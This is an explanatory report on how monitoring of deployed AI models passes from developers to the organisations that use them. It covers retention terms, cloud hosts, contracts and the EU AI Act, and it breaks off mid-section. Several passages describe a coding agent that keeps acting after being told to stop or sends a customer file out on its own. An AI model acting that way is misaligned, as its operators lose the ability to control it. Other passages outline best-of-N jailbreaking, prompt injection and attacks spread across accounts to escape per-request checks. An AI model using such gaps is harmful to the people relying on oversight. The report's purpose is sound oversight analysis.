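# Handing the monitoring of deployed AI models from developers to the organisations that use them

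## Who can see what a deployed model does

Deployment monitoring means recording and examining what an AI model does in real use, to find misuse by people and harmful conduct by the model itself. Most of these models are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which take in text or images (the prompt) and produce text, code or instructions for other software (the response). The company that trains a model, the developer, tests it before release. Those tests cover only the situations the testers thought of, so the developer also needs to know what the model does once other organisations build it into their work.

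A developer sees only part of what its deployed model does. Some customers arrange for the developer to discard their data immediately. Others reach the model through a cloud company that doesn't share the data with the developer. Much of the effect of a model's answers also occurs on computers or in people's lives, where no AI company can observe it. Acceptable-use policies (the developers' lists of forbidden and conditional uses), contracts and the EU's AI Act therefore assign much of the monitoring to the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. Since 2026, developers have also been building monitoring systems that leave the records in the deployer's own cloud. These arrangements help only if the deployer notices what the developer misses and passes it on.

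### The parties

For example, a bank might use a language model for programming and lending. Its programmers work with a coding agent, a program in which the model reads files, writes code and runs commands over many steps with little supervision. Its loan officers use a tool that reads credit applications and recommends whether to lend.

The bank is the deployer of both the coding agent and the credit tool. It reaches the coding agent's model through a cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs models from several developers on its own machines. It bought the credit tool from an application builder, a software firm that wrote the model's instructions, connected the model to credit records and pays for it under the firm's own account. The programmers and loan officers are the end users. The applicant whose loan the bank refuses is affected by the decision, but she never uses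 the model and has no account with anyone in the chain.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google develops and hosts the Gemini models, and a bank that writes its own credit tool is both builder and deployer. The roles matter because each gives access to different information. A developer may see prompts from thousands of customers without knowing anything about the people behind them, while a bank knows its own customers and loans but can't see what happens at other banks.

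### What a developer monitors by default

In the simplest arrangement, a customer calls the model directly over the developer's API (application programming interface, the connection through which one program sends requests to another). Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how classifiers check the exchange for particular kinds of policy violation while the main model works on its answer. The classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or trained to detect these violations, and several can run at once, each checking for a different type of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether.

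Other checks cover more than a single interaction. Anthropic's software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal activity that looks harmless in any single interaction, such as an automated influence operation. Investigators also compare an account's behaviour with typical usage and with outside reports on attackers.

Those checks need stored text. OpenAI's API documentation describes abuse-monitoring logs that cover all use of the API and may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's policy is less clear. Its page *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as it stood in June 2026, says that the company deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days,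 but keeps flagged ones for up to two years and the classifiers' scores on them for up to seven years. *API and data retention*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation of November 2026, says that conversation content "is not retained by default", except for the company's most capable models. The later wording may cover only what individual features store. Customers who need to know whether Anthropic still has last week's prompts would do better to check their contract than either page.

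Employees read little of this material. Anthropic requires conversations with some of its models to be retained, but by default none of its staff can read them, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers gets access in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

The developer can then warn, suspend or ban the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The ban total includes consumer as well as business accounts, and it doesn't show how much misuse went undetected. Banning an account works against a lone fraudster, but it works much less well when one dishonest programmer at a bank shares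 an account with several thousand colleagues. The developer then needs somebody inside the bank to find the person.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Many organisations do not want a developer to hold their data for even 30 days. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer discards prompts and responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI's staff cannot review the content. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use ZDR, and OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. The developer thus gives up its record of how the model is used, and the customer takes on the duty to monitor that use.

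Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated checks still run on each request, and the developer still learns the results. Anthropic keeps the classifier results of its ZDR customers so that it can enforce its usage policy. If its safety systems flag a session, it may also keep the prompts and responses for up to two years. OpenAI's promise is stricter in ordinary operation, but OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models. It must give written notice, and the withdrawal must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. OpenAI may then store flagged content and have people read it.

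Child sexual abuse material is the fixed exception. US law requires OpenAI to report it, so OpenAI scans images and files on submission and keeps any image that its classifier flags for manual review, whatever the customer's retention settings. This works under ZDR because one image is enough to establish the offence. According to Anthropic, 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it sent in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, came from hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Hash matching does not require a month of history, but few other harms can be established from a single item.

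Customers can also put their own data outside ZDR by using features it does not cover, which Anthropic's API does not block. One such feature is batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. Anthropic keeps this data for 29 days. A bank might use batch processing for credit applications that arrive throughout the day and can wait until night, and so leave a month of loan files with Anthropic while believing that ZDR covers them.

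### The same model by different routes

On a cloud platform, who can see what a model does depends mostly on who operates the service. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock, its platform for other companies' models. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS shares no content with the models' developers. Where a developer requires human review as a condition of access, AWS's own staff carry it out. What AWS keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores flagged traffic of most OpenAI models and all traffic of the Claude Fable models. The rule for OpenAI models doesn't cover the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can run them, even when AWS hosts them. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing, whatever setting the customer has chosen.

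On Microsoft's Azure, who can see the bank's prompts depends on which model the bank chooses. If it uses an OpenAI model, Microsoft runs the model and OpenAI has no access to the prompts. Microsoft's software checks for signs of recurring abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. The review is automated at first, and authorised employees follow up if necessary. They can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. If the bank uses Claude on Azure, Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the service, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* provides for Anthropic to review flagged content. Even when the content stays on Azure's infrastructure, the classifier scores go to Anthropic's systems.

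AWS and Google also each offer Claude in two versions. Anthropic handles the data on "Claude Platform on AWS", and AWS handles it on Bedrock. Google Cloud has an "Anthropic managed" version and a "Google managed" version. The bank's purchasing department may decide whether Anthropic can see the bank's traffic when it chooses between two products with similar names.

Google first uses classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. If they detect any, Google Cloud may log the prompts and have employees assess them. Customers can apply to opt out of this logging, and those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. A large bank could well have such an agreement, in which case Google would monitor one of its bigger customers less than most others. The exemption does not cover models Google designates "Advanced AI", for which it logs everything.

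These terms moved several times in 2026, which is why each row below carries a date.

| Access route | What the developer can see | What others keep or review | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API, default logs | OpenAI: prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Anthropic: deletion within 30 days, but up to 2 years for flagged content | The customer's own logs, if it keeps any | OpenAI, 6 November 2026; Anthropic, 8 June 2026 |
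| Direct API with ZDR | Results of automated checks. OpenAI: also images flagged as possible child abuse. Anthropic: also flagged sessions, for up to 2 years | The customer's own logs, if it keeps any | OpenAI, 6 November 2026; Anthropic, 10 November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | No content | AWS: flagged traffic of most OpenAI models and all Claude Fable traffic, for up to 30 days; AWS staff may review the Fable traffic | AWS, 17 October 2026; AWS, 23 November 2026 |
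| Google Cloud, Google-managed models | Accounts conflict for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (see below) | Google: suspicious prompts for up to 90 days; all "Advanced AI" traffic for up to 30 days | Google Cloud, 25 August 2026; Anthropic, 10 November 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | No content | Microsoft: samples of suspicious traffic | Microsoft, 1 May 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure, Claude models | Flagged content, classifier scores and usage data | The customer's own logs, if it keeps any | Anthropic, 26 November 2026 |
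| Open weights on the customer's own machines | Nothing, unless the customer sends it | Only what the customer keeps | No service terms; follows from the set-up |

A table row can go out of date within months, as happened with Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 there had to choose a setting that sent prompts and responses to Anthropic, with 30-day retention and human review. By November AWS had reclassified that setting as "legacy" and shared nothing with Anthropic, so customers who had agreed to the transfer in the summer were now getting review by AWS instead, without having changed anything. Google Cloud may have made a similar change. In August it still required Fable 5 customers to share the data with Anthropic, but by October Anthropic said that the data stays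 in Google's cloud. Both changes stem from Anthropic's June 2026 rule that someone must retain traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, which in turn led to systems that keep the records with the customer.

The open-weight row is the most extreme case. When a bank downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, no developer or host sees even a classifier score, so the model goes unmonitored unless the bank monitors it.

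### Four kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is model activity, or a consequence of it, that a party cannot see or does not examine. Developers have at least four kinds of blind spot, and a deployer is better placed to cover some than others.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a flagged request may leave a score behind, and an unflagged one leaves no text. This matters most when investigators learn of a new way to trick a model and can't search last month's traffic for it. A deployer can fill this gap completely by keeping its own logs, because every prompt leaves from its systems and every response returns to them. Anthropic recommends that Azure customers log their activity over a rolling period of at least 30 days, but this is only a recommendation. A bank that chose ZDR to reduce the number of places that hold its confidential data may be reluctant to create another.

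Other companies hold some of the content that a developer cannot see. Anthropic cannot read the bank's Bedrock traffic, though AWS may have 30 days of it. AWS's reviewers look for abuse on behalf of AWS, which does not commit in either of its two documents to telling the developer what they found. The deployer may lack access too. On Bedrock, AWS may retain data for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve through the API. With the credit tool, the bank's position is much like the developer's, because the requests run through the application builder's account. The loan officer sees a recommendation, but what the tool put into the prompt and what else the model wrote may exist only in the builder's logs, which the bank can see only if the builder agrees.

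Some tasks are split across requests that nobody can link together. A check on a single request usually covers the earlier turns of the same conversation, because the request includes them, but it doesn't cover other conversations or accounts. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each looks like a single odd request, and the attack is recognisable only from the series. Espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests. OpenAI concedes that its existing checks for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers assess each interaction by itself, and that some serious risks become visible only across several.

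The deployer is best placed to connect related requests within its own organisation. A bank, for example, knows that forty requests belong to one programmer and one work order, and if he uses two developers' models for the job, only the bank can see both sets of requests. But the deployer can't see requests made at other organisations. If an attacker spreads a campaign over accounts at twenty companies, each company has only a fraction of the evidence, and only the developer or the cloud host could connect it. If a handover of monitoring removes their access to the content, that ability is lost, even if every customer monitors its own use carefully.

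The last kind is consequences outside the conversation. Many of the tools a coding agent uses run on the customer's side. The model writes a command, the bank's software executes it, and the result goes back in the next prompt. Anthropic lists its tools for running commands, editing text files and operating a computer among these, and the screenshots from the computer-use tool stay with the customer. Even with full logs, the developer sees only the command and whatever output comes back, so it would not see that a script ran again later and wiped a table. The developer sees even less of the consequences of credit decisions, because the model writes only a few lines of recommendation and the harm, such as a refused mortgage, happens outside the conversation.

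The case for relying on deployers is strongest for observing the consequences of a model's output. A bank that uses a model to recommend lending decisions has the database, the complaints and the repayment records, which the developer could not replace with any amount of logging. But these records sit in different departments, and the bank must connect them to the model's output. Some consequences are also invisible to the bank. An applicant it wrongly refused may borrow elsewhere and repay in full, and the bank will never learn that the recommendation was a mistake.

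### Misuse by people and misconduct by models

Everything so far applies to two different problems. The first is that a person may use the model to do harm, as when a programmer at the bank has the coding agent write a program that copies customer data to his home computer. The second is that the model may do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop.

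Developers' default monitoring was designed to catch misuse. Classifiers flag violations of a usage policy, and developers sanction the accounts responsible. Neither measure is suited to a model that misbehaves while working for an honest user. Suspending a programmer whose agent ignored his instructions would punish the victim and leave the model unchanged. A bank using the agent can revoke its permissions or stop using it, but only the developer can change the model for everyone else, and it must learn of the case to do so.

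A log alone is often not enough to identify the cause of a problem. Suppose a log shows a bank's agent sending a customer file to an unknown server. A programmer at the bank may have told it to. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in a document that the agent read, an attack called prompt injection. Or the agent may have sent the file on its own as a way to finish its task. The bank and the developer each have evidence that the other needs. The bank can interview the programmer and look at the document. The developer can check whether agents at other customers have done the same thing, if it has their records.

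The deployer is also a poor monitor of its own misuse. If the bank's management decides to use the credit tool in a way the developer's policy forbids, the bank will have excellent records of it but little reason to share them with anyone.

### The monitoring chain

Before a developer can correct the cause of a harmful event, someone must do more than see it. Someone must record the event, examine the record, recognise what happened as harmful, and report it to a party that can do something about it, and that party must then act. These five steps are the monitoring chain.

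If the agent that ignored an order to stop runs on Bedrock, with a model for which AWS retains nothing, neither AWS nor Anthropic has a record of the session, so only the bank can report what happened. To do so, the bank has to log the session and have a person or program review the log. A programmer who reviews it has to recognise that the model disobeyed, which he could easily mistake for a bug in his own set-up. He then has to tell someone beyond his immediate colleagues, and the report has to reach Anthropic in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the behaviour. Anthropic then has to act on it. If any of these steps fails, the next customer will get an agent with the same problem.

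Handing monitoring to customers fills a blind spot only if someone carries out all five steps of the chain for the events in it. Otherwise those events still go unmonitored, for example because the developer could not see the log and the bank that now holds it never reads it. Different parties can carry out different steps. The bank might record the events, a security contractor examine them and the developer act on them. A contract that makes the customer responsible for its users' conduct provides none of the five steps by itself, and a complete set of logs provides only one.

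Communication can also fail in the other direction, when a host notices something and tries to reach the customer. If AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it may request an explanation through the email address on the customer's account. AWS asks customers to make sure somebody reads that mail, and it may suspend those who do not answer.

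## What acceptable-use policies and contracts oblige customers to monitor

A company that buys access to a model agrees to an acceptable-use policy and to a contract that makes the policy binding. Four kinds of clause in these documents are relevant to monitoring. Some forbid certain uses, and others allow a risky use on conditions, such as human review. A few require the customer to monitor its own users or agents. The rest require the customer to answer the developer's questions or notify it of problems.

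Developers write at length about forbidden uses but much less about monitoring for them. The usual clause makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account but lets the customer decide whether to monitor that activity.

The documents differ in age. ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms, dates Anthropic's current usage policy to 12 November 2026, but the commercial terms it captured in October 2026 were still the June 2025 version. OpenAI's usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026, and its online services agreement is dated May 2025. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services dates from April 2025.

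### Forbidden uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both ban weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI also forbids political campaigning and real-money gambling. Anthropic has no general ban on either, and its election rules mostly cover deception and voter suppression. However, Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content, which OpenAI bans only in narrower cases, such as when it involves minors or lacks consent. A firm that uses both companies' models in one product therefore has to monitor for two different sets of violations.

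In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman found the same variety in a larger sample, counting 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers. He also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies since then, so his survey is now a historical baseline.

A classifier can check some prohibitions from the text alone, but others depend on facts that only the customer has. Anthropic forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's permission, but allows it with permission. If a programmer at the bank asks a coding agent to break into a payment server, the request looks the same whether or not the bank gave permission. The bank's security department knows whether it ordered such a test, but the policy doesn't require the bank to check the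 programmer's requests against the tests it ordered.

The prohibitions also limit how a customer may monitor people. Anthropic forbids tracking a person's online activities or communications without consent, except for content moderation. A bank that wants to use Claude to read its programmers' sessions for signs of data theft would be wise to get their consent first. If Claude then recommends disciplining one of them, Anthropic treats the recommendation as high-risk and requires a qualified person to review it. OpenAI also forbids monitoring people's private information without their authorisation.

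### Conditions on high-risk uses

The bank's credit tool falls under Anthropic's strictest conditions. A qualified person "must meaningfully review" each recommendation before the bank acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. Approvals need this review as well as refusals. Anthropic waives the review for certain decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for granting a loan. The bank must also tell the applicant clearly that it used AI.

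OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions" without human review in sensitive areas, including credit. It doesn't specify who must do the review or how thorough the review must be. Microsoft requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that may affect someone's finances, legal position or job, which is about as vague, but it also requires the customer to disclose that a decision comes from AI.

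Anthropic's 2025 policy update limited its conditions to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. A software firm that sold credit recommendations to a bank could have argued that the conditions did not apply to it. That argument looks much weaker under the November 2026 text, which covers any high-risk recommendation used "to implement a decision".

OpenAI now requires human review only for high-stakes actions. Its *Business Terms*, an older contract, told every customer to evaluate outputs "by utilizing human review as appropriate". The OpenAI agreement of May 2025 still makes customers solely responsible for evaluating outputs but no longer mentions human review. That requirement is now in the usage policy.

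Reviewing individual decisions is a weak form of monitoring. A loan officer might overrule the credit tool forty times in a month because it keeps marking down applicants from one district. She has done the review Anthropic asks for and found a fault that the developer or the application builder would want to know about. But no clause requires the bank to count the overrulings, look for a pattern or tell anyone.

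Anthropic asks for something closer to live monitoring when a model controls equipment that could injure people. A qualified person must be able to observe and stop the equipment at any time. The equipment must also enforce its own limits on things like speed or temperature, whatever the model outputs.

### Duties to watch users and agents

Microsoft gives customers the most explicit monitoring duties. Applications built on its AI services must have measures "to detect fraudulent user behavior in account creation and during use". Customers must test their applications continuously, control their inputs and outputs, and give users a channel for reporting abuse. Customers that build autonomous systems must also enable people to monitor the systems' decisions and actions, detect anomalies and intervene.

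Even these clauses leave most of the design of the monitoring to the customer. Microsoft doesn't specify how long to keep logs, what share of sessions to examine or how fast to respond to an anomaly. A bank could claim to comply either by reading a random sample of its agent's sessions every Friday or by running automated checks on every command. The code requires customers to follow it "in good faith", so it would be hard to prove that a customer who had made some effort was in breach.

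OpenAI imposes a comparable duty to review what agents do. Its *Service terms* (2026) require anyone who uses "dots" and related features, which take actions and share content on the user's behalf, to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". OpenAI says this includes setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications". The duty covers OpenAI's own agent features, but it is unclear whether it also covers an agent that a bank builds itself on the API.

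OpenAI relies on holding ordinary API customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including that of people who reach the model through a customer's own application. Customers must not "permit" those people to break OpenAI's policies, a term OpenAI doesn't define. A customer that saw a violation and did nothing has surely permitted it, but one that never looked could argue that it permitted nothing, although it would still be responsible for the activity.

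Anthropic's January 2024 terms required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own customers and end users followed its acceptable-use policy. The current terms say only that the customer and its users may use the services in compliance with the policy. This weakens the obligation to monitor, since making an effort would normally have involved some checking. A lawyer might still call the new wording stricter, because a customer can no longer defend itself by showing that it tried. The current *Usage Policy* makes customers responsible for ensuring that their agents comply, including when the agents act through browsers or connected systems, but doesn't require them to monitor the agents or their users.

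There is a reasonable case for holding customers to results, because a hospital, a game studio and a bank need very different monitoring, and a single method prescribed by the developer would be wrong for most of them. Liability also gives the customer a reason to find a method that works. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, covering its costs if a third party makes a claim over the customer's application or a use that breaks the agreement. The agreement generally limits each side's liability to twelve months of fees, but the limit doesn't apply to this indemnity.

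An indemnity encourages a customer to monitor only if somebody would discover the harm and trace it to the customer. If a credit tool wrongly refuses people who never find out why, there will be no claim and so nothing to indemnify. The same is true if an agent deletes records it was meant to keep and nobody notices. Liability therefore gives customers most reason to watch for harms that would have come to light anyway, which are not the ones a developer most needs help with.

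### Duties to answer and to notify

Anthropic's customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with its usage policy, including requests to verify who the customer is and how it uses the service. This clause lets Anthropic ask about things it can't see, such as what a credit tool's recommendations led to. But it doesn't require customers to keep records, so a bank with no logs could truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

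Google Cloud may also ask a customer to clarify flagged prompts, and may suspend a customer that fails to address the behaviour. AWS may similarly suspend a customer that doesn't reply to its questions. OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend an end user's account when that person has broken the agreement, and may suspend the account itself if the customer doesn't act promptly.

Customers have narrower duties to volunteer information. OpenAI's customers must report unauthorised access to their account or the services once they learn of it. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for American schools, has a similar clause for compromised accounts. Microsoft goes further and tells customers to report "immediately" if they suspect abusive or illegal use of an AI service. It asks for evidence of the abuse and any service information returned with the API call, which helps Microsoft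 find the request in its own systems.

All of these duties begin when the customer suspects or becomes aware of a problem, so a customer that never examines its logs will rarely have to report anything.

The policies and contracts also concern misuse by people far more than misconduct by models. If the bank's coding agent keeps running after being told to stop, nobody has broken into the account and the programmer hasn't misused the agent, so the bank has no clear duty to tell OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic invites users to email it about outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful, but words this as a request ("please notify us"). Microsoft requires customers that build autonomous systems to have controls to "warn of and remediate failures", but doesn't specify whom the controls should warn.

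Open-weight licences can require even less. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model on conditions that mostly concern copyright notices. It doesn't list forbidden uses or require anyone to monitor users or report anything. Some other open-weight licences, such as Meta's for its Llama models, include an acceptable-use policy, but the developer still receives no traffic that it could use to check whether users comply.

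| Text | Human review or disclosure | Watching users or agents | Answering or notifying | Monitoring demanded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: usage policy and commercial terms | Both, in detail | Responsibility for compliance, including by agents | Must answer reasonable requests; invited to report harmful outputs | No, except that someone must be able to observe and stop dangerous equipment |
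| OpenAI: usage policies and services agreement | Human review of high-stakes actions | Must not "permit" violations by end users | Must report unauthorised access | No, responsibility for the result |
| OpenAI: service terms for agent features | Oversight suited to the task | Must review actions and communications | None specific to agents | Yes, for these features |
| Microsoft: code of conduct | Both, in general terms | Must detect fraudulent users, test continuously and make autonomous systems monitorable | Must report suspected abuse "immediately" | Yes, method left open |
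| AWS: Bedrock abuse-detection rules | None | Responsibility for end users' inputs and outputs | May lose access if it doesn't answer | No, responsibility for the result |
| Google Cloud: abuse-monitoring rules | None | None; Google does its own monitoring | May lose access if it doesn't address the behaviour | No |
| gpt-oss: Apache 2.0 licence | None | None | None | No |

The rows for AWS and Google Cloud cover only those companies' own rules on abuse detection. A customer that uses another company's model through a cloud host usually must also follow the model developer's rules. For example, Google Cloud applies Anthropic's commercial terms to Claude, so the bank may have to answer questions from both companies about the same prompt.

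### How duties pass down the chain

The credit tool involves a longer chain of contracts. The developer has a contract with the application builder, the builder has one with the bank, and the bank has one with the applicant if it lends to her. A contract ordinarily binds only the parties that agreed to it. Anthropic says its usage policy applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude, but a loan officer who has never dealt with Anthropic may not know the policy exists. In practice, Anthropic's leverage over the officer comes from its ability to suspend the builder's account.

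The builder therefore has to copy the developer's rules into its own contract with the bank. Developers expressly require this in a few places. OpenAI requires customers who offer its voice-creation feature to make their end users follow the same rules on consent and disclosure. Microsoft requires customers who offer personalised voices to outsiders to either inform those users of its conditions or have them accept binding terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require companies that give their staff Claude accounts to tell them that the employer can access their data and that Anthropic's policies apply to them.

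For most other duties, the builder must work out what to pass on. This is difficult for human review, which Anthropic requires of anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. That plausibly includes both the builder and the bank, but the builder employs no loan officers. It can put a review clause in the contract and design the screen so that no decision goes through until an officer confirms it. Whether the officer reads the file first depends on the bank. If she doesn't, the builder has broken its promise to Anthropic, and it won't know unless its contract also lets it inspect the bank's records.

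The applicant has no duties, because she hasn't promised anything to anyone in the chain, yet she is the person most likely to notice a wrong refusal. Anthropic requires the bank to tell her that it used AI, but the bank doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. If she suspects that the model treats people like her unfairly, she can complain to the bank, which may complain to the builder. She can't complain to the developer because she has no way of knowing who it is.

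Before a project at the bank can use a model that Google Cloud designates "Advanced AI", someone must accept an extra safety addendum. Google requires that person to have authority to bind the organisation, but anyone with a particular administrator permission is technically able to accept it. An engineer with that permission could accept the addendum while setting up a project, and the compliance staff who would have to answer Google's questions might never see it. Organisations can prevent this by restricting the permission.

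A contract can also stay in force after the arrangement it was written for has changed. For its most capable models, Anthropic's terms override any promise of zero data retention and allow it to review the traffic, even when a customer reaches the models through a cloud platform. But AWS now keeps that traffic on Bedrock and doesn't share it with Anthropic, so bank staff who read only the Anthropic contract would wrongly think Anthropic was checking it.

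According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI vetted applications before launch through a process called "App Review" until November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. In November 2026 it brought back prior approval, but only for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. A firm that merely builds a model into its product is exempt, so the credit tool could start processing loan applications before OpenAI knows it exists.

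### Technical aids

One tool that makes the contractual duties easier to carry out is an identifier for the end user. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both let customers attach to each request a code that stands for the person who made it. The companies advise customers to use a hash or another opaque code. A hash is a string that software computes from, say, an email address, and the same address always gives the same string. The developer can then see that forty suspicious requests came from one person and give the code to the customer, who can look up who that person is. If the developer sees only the traffic and the customer never examines it, neither could trace the requests to that person alone.

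The identifier also lets the developer ask the customer to remove one user instead of suspending a shared account. But its reliability depends on the customer's records. If a customer gives the same person a new identifier every day, or a user opens ten accounts, the identifiers will not show that the activity comes from one person. A plain hash of an email address also protects privacy less well than it seems to, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and compare the results. A random code that only the customer can match to a name avoids this problem.

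OpenAI offers a free moderation service that checks content for customers. The customer's software sends it a text or an image, and it returns scores for categories such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The customer decides what to do with a high score. Microsoft sells a similar service, Azure AI Content Safety, and expressly allows customers to send it harmful material for checking, but not to use it to collect such material. Both companies receive the content they check, which matters to a customer that chose zero data retention. Such categories also cover only part of a usage policy and don't show, for example, whether a qualified person reviewed a loan refusal.

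Open safeguard models let an organisation check content without sending it to an outside service. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, take a written policy and a piece of content and judge whether the content breaks the policy. Because the weights are public, a bank can run one on its own servers and write rules that no general service would have, such as "flag any reply that promises a customer a loan". The developer learns nothing from these checks unless the bank reports what it finds.

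When staff use a chat product instead of the API, the customer's administrators may already have the access they need to monitor use. In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators may be able to read employees' conversations and see usage logs. OpenAI leaves it to the customer to obtain any consent this requires.

No developer's general terms require customers to use all these aids, but OpenAI gives business customers a financial reason to use some of them. It normally covers a business customer's costs if someone claims that the model's output infringes copyright or similar rights. It withdraws that protection if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. This incentive protects the owners of copyrights and patents more directly than it protects a borrower who is refused a loan.

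### Example: a bank launches a customer-service agent

Suppose the bank's own engineers build an agent on Claude and put it on the bank's website. They use Claude through Anthropic's API under zero data retention. The agent can answer questions, block lost cards, refund fees and change overdraft limits.

The bank must tell people that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product interface. When a customer asks the agent to block her card, nobody needs to review the request, because the agent is carrying out a decision that a person has already made. But if a change to her overdraft limit relies on the model's judgement, Anthropic treats it as a credit decision, so a qualified employee must review it first and the bank must tell her that AI was involved. These two requirements don't apply if the agent only uses a fixed formula.

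What the agent says is harder to control than what it does. A customer may ask which of the bank's funds to buy. The agent can explain how funds work, but a personal recommendation needs review before it reaches her. A live chat leaves no time for that, so the agent has to keep to general information or pass her to an adviser. The bank can write this into the agent's instructions. To find out whether the agent follows them, someone must read transcripts or run a check on them, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require the bank to do either.

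The bank's duties would change if it built the same agent on another service. If it used a Microsoft AI service, it would need measures to detect fraudulent users, a channel for complaints, continuous testing and a way for staff to monitor and interrupt the agent. If it used OpenAI's API, it would be responsible for everything its users did, and OpenAI could ask it to suspend a user who broke the rules.

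Suppose Anthropic's classifiers flag a run of chats in which users seem to be getting the agent to write phishing emails, and Anthropic asks the bank to explain. The contract doesn't list the records the bank must produce. A useful answer would show which application was involved, which tools the agent can use, whether the chats came from one user or many, and what the bank did about them. If Anthropic also asked about overdrafts, a policy document promising human review would not be enough, because the bank would need to show who reviewed each change, what the model had recommended and whether the reviewer ever disagreed.

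Under zero data retention, the unflagged chats from the same users exist only if the bank logged them. A bank without those logs could still produce its contract, its instructions to the agent and a screenshot of the AI notice, but it could not say how many other phishing emails the agent had written.

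## What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

Most developers' contracts let customers decide whether to monitor what a model does. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, will require deployers to monitor high-risk AI systems, but only these, from December 2027 at the earliest.

A bank's duties under the Act depend on whether the system is high-risk, whether the bank is its deployer or its provider, and when the rules start to apply to that system. Banks outside the EU may also have duties, because the Act covers foreign deployers if their system's output is used in the EU.

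### Which systems are high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their purpose. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

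Consumer lending comes under essential services. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it to evaluate the creditworthiness of a natural person, which is what the bank's credit tool does. This wording does not cover a tool that assesses only companies. Draft guidelines that the European Commission proposed in May 2026 would narrow the category further. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), they treat mortgages and bank accounts as essential services, but not premium credit cards. On that reading, a tool sold only for premium card applications would not be high-risk, even if it used the same model and made the same mistakes as a high-risk tool sold for mortgage applications.

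A bank would be unwise to plan its monitoring around that distinction, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Annex III also has exemptions. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* mentions systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. The builder of the credit tool might claim that the tool only tidies up loan files for the officer. That claim would probably fail, because the Act never exempts an Annex III system that profiles people, and predicting from someone's finances whether she will repay is profiling. However, the builder makes this assessment and must document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see. The bank should ask too,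 since a mistake by the builder could leave the bank unaware that it has any duties.

### Deployer or provider

A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority". Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act.

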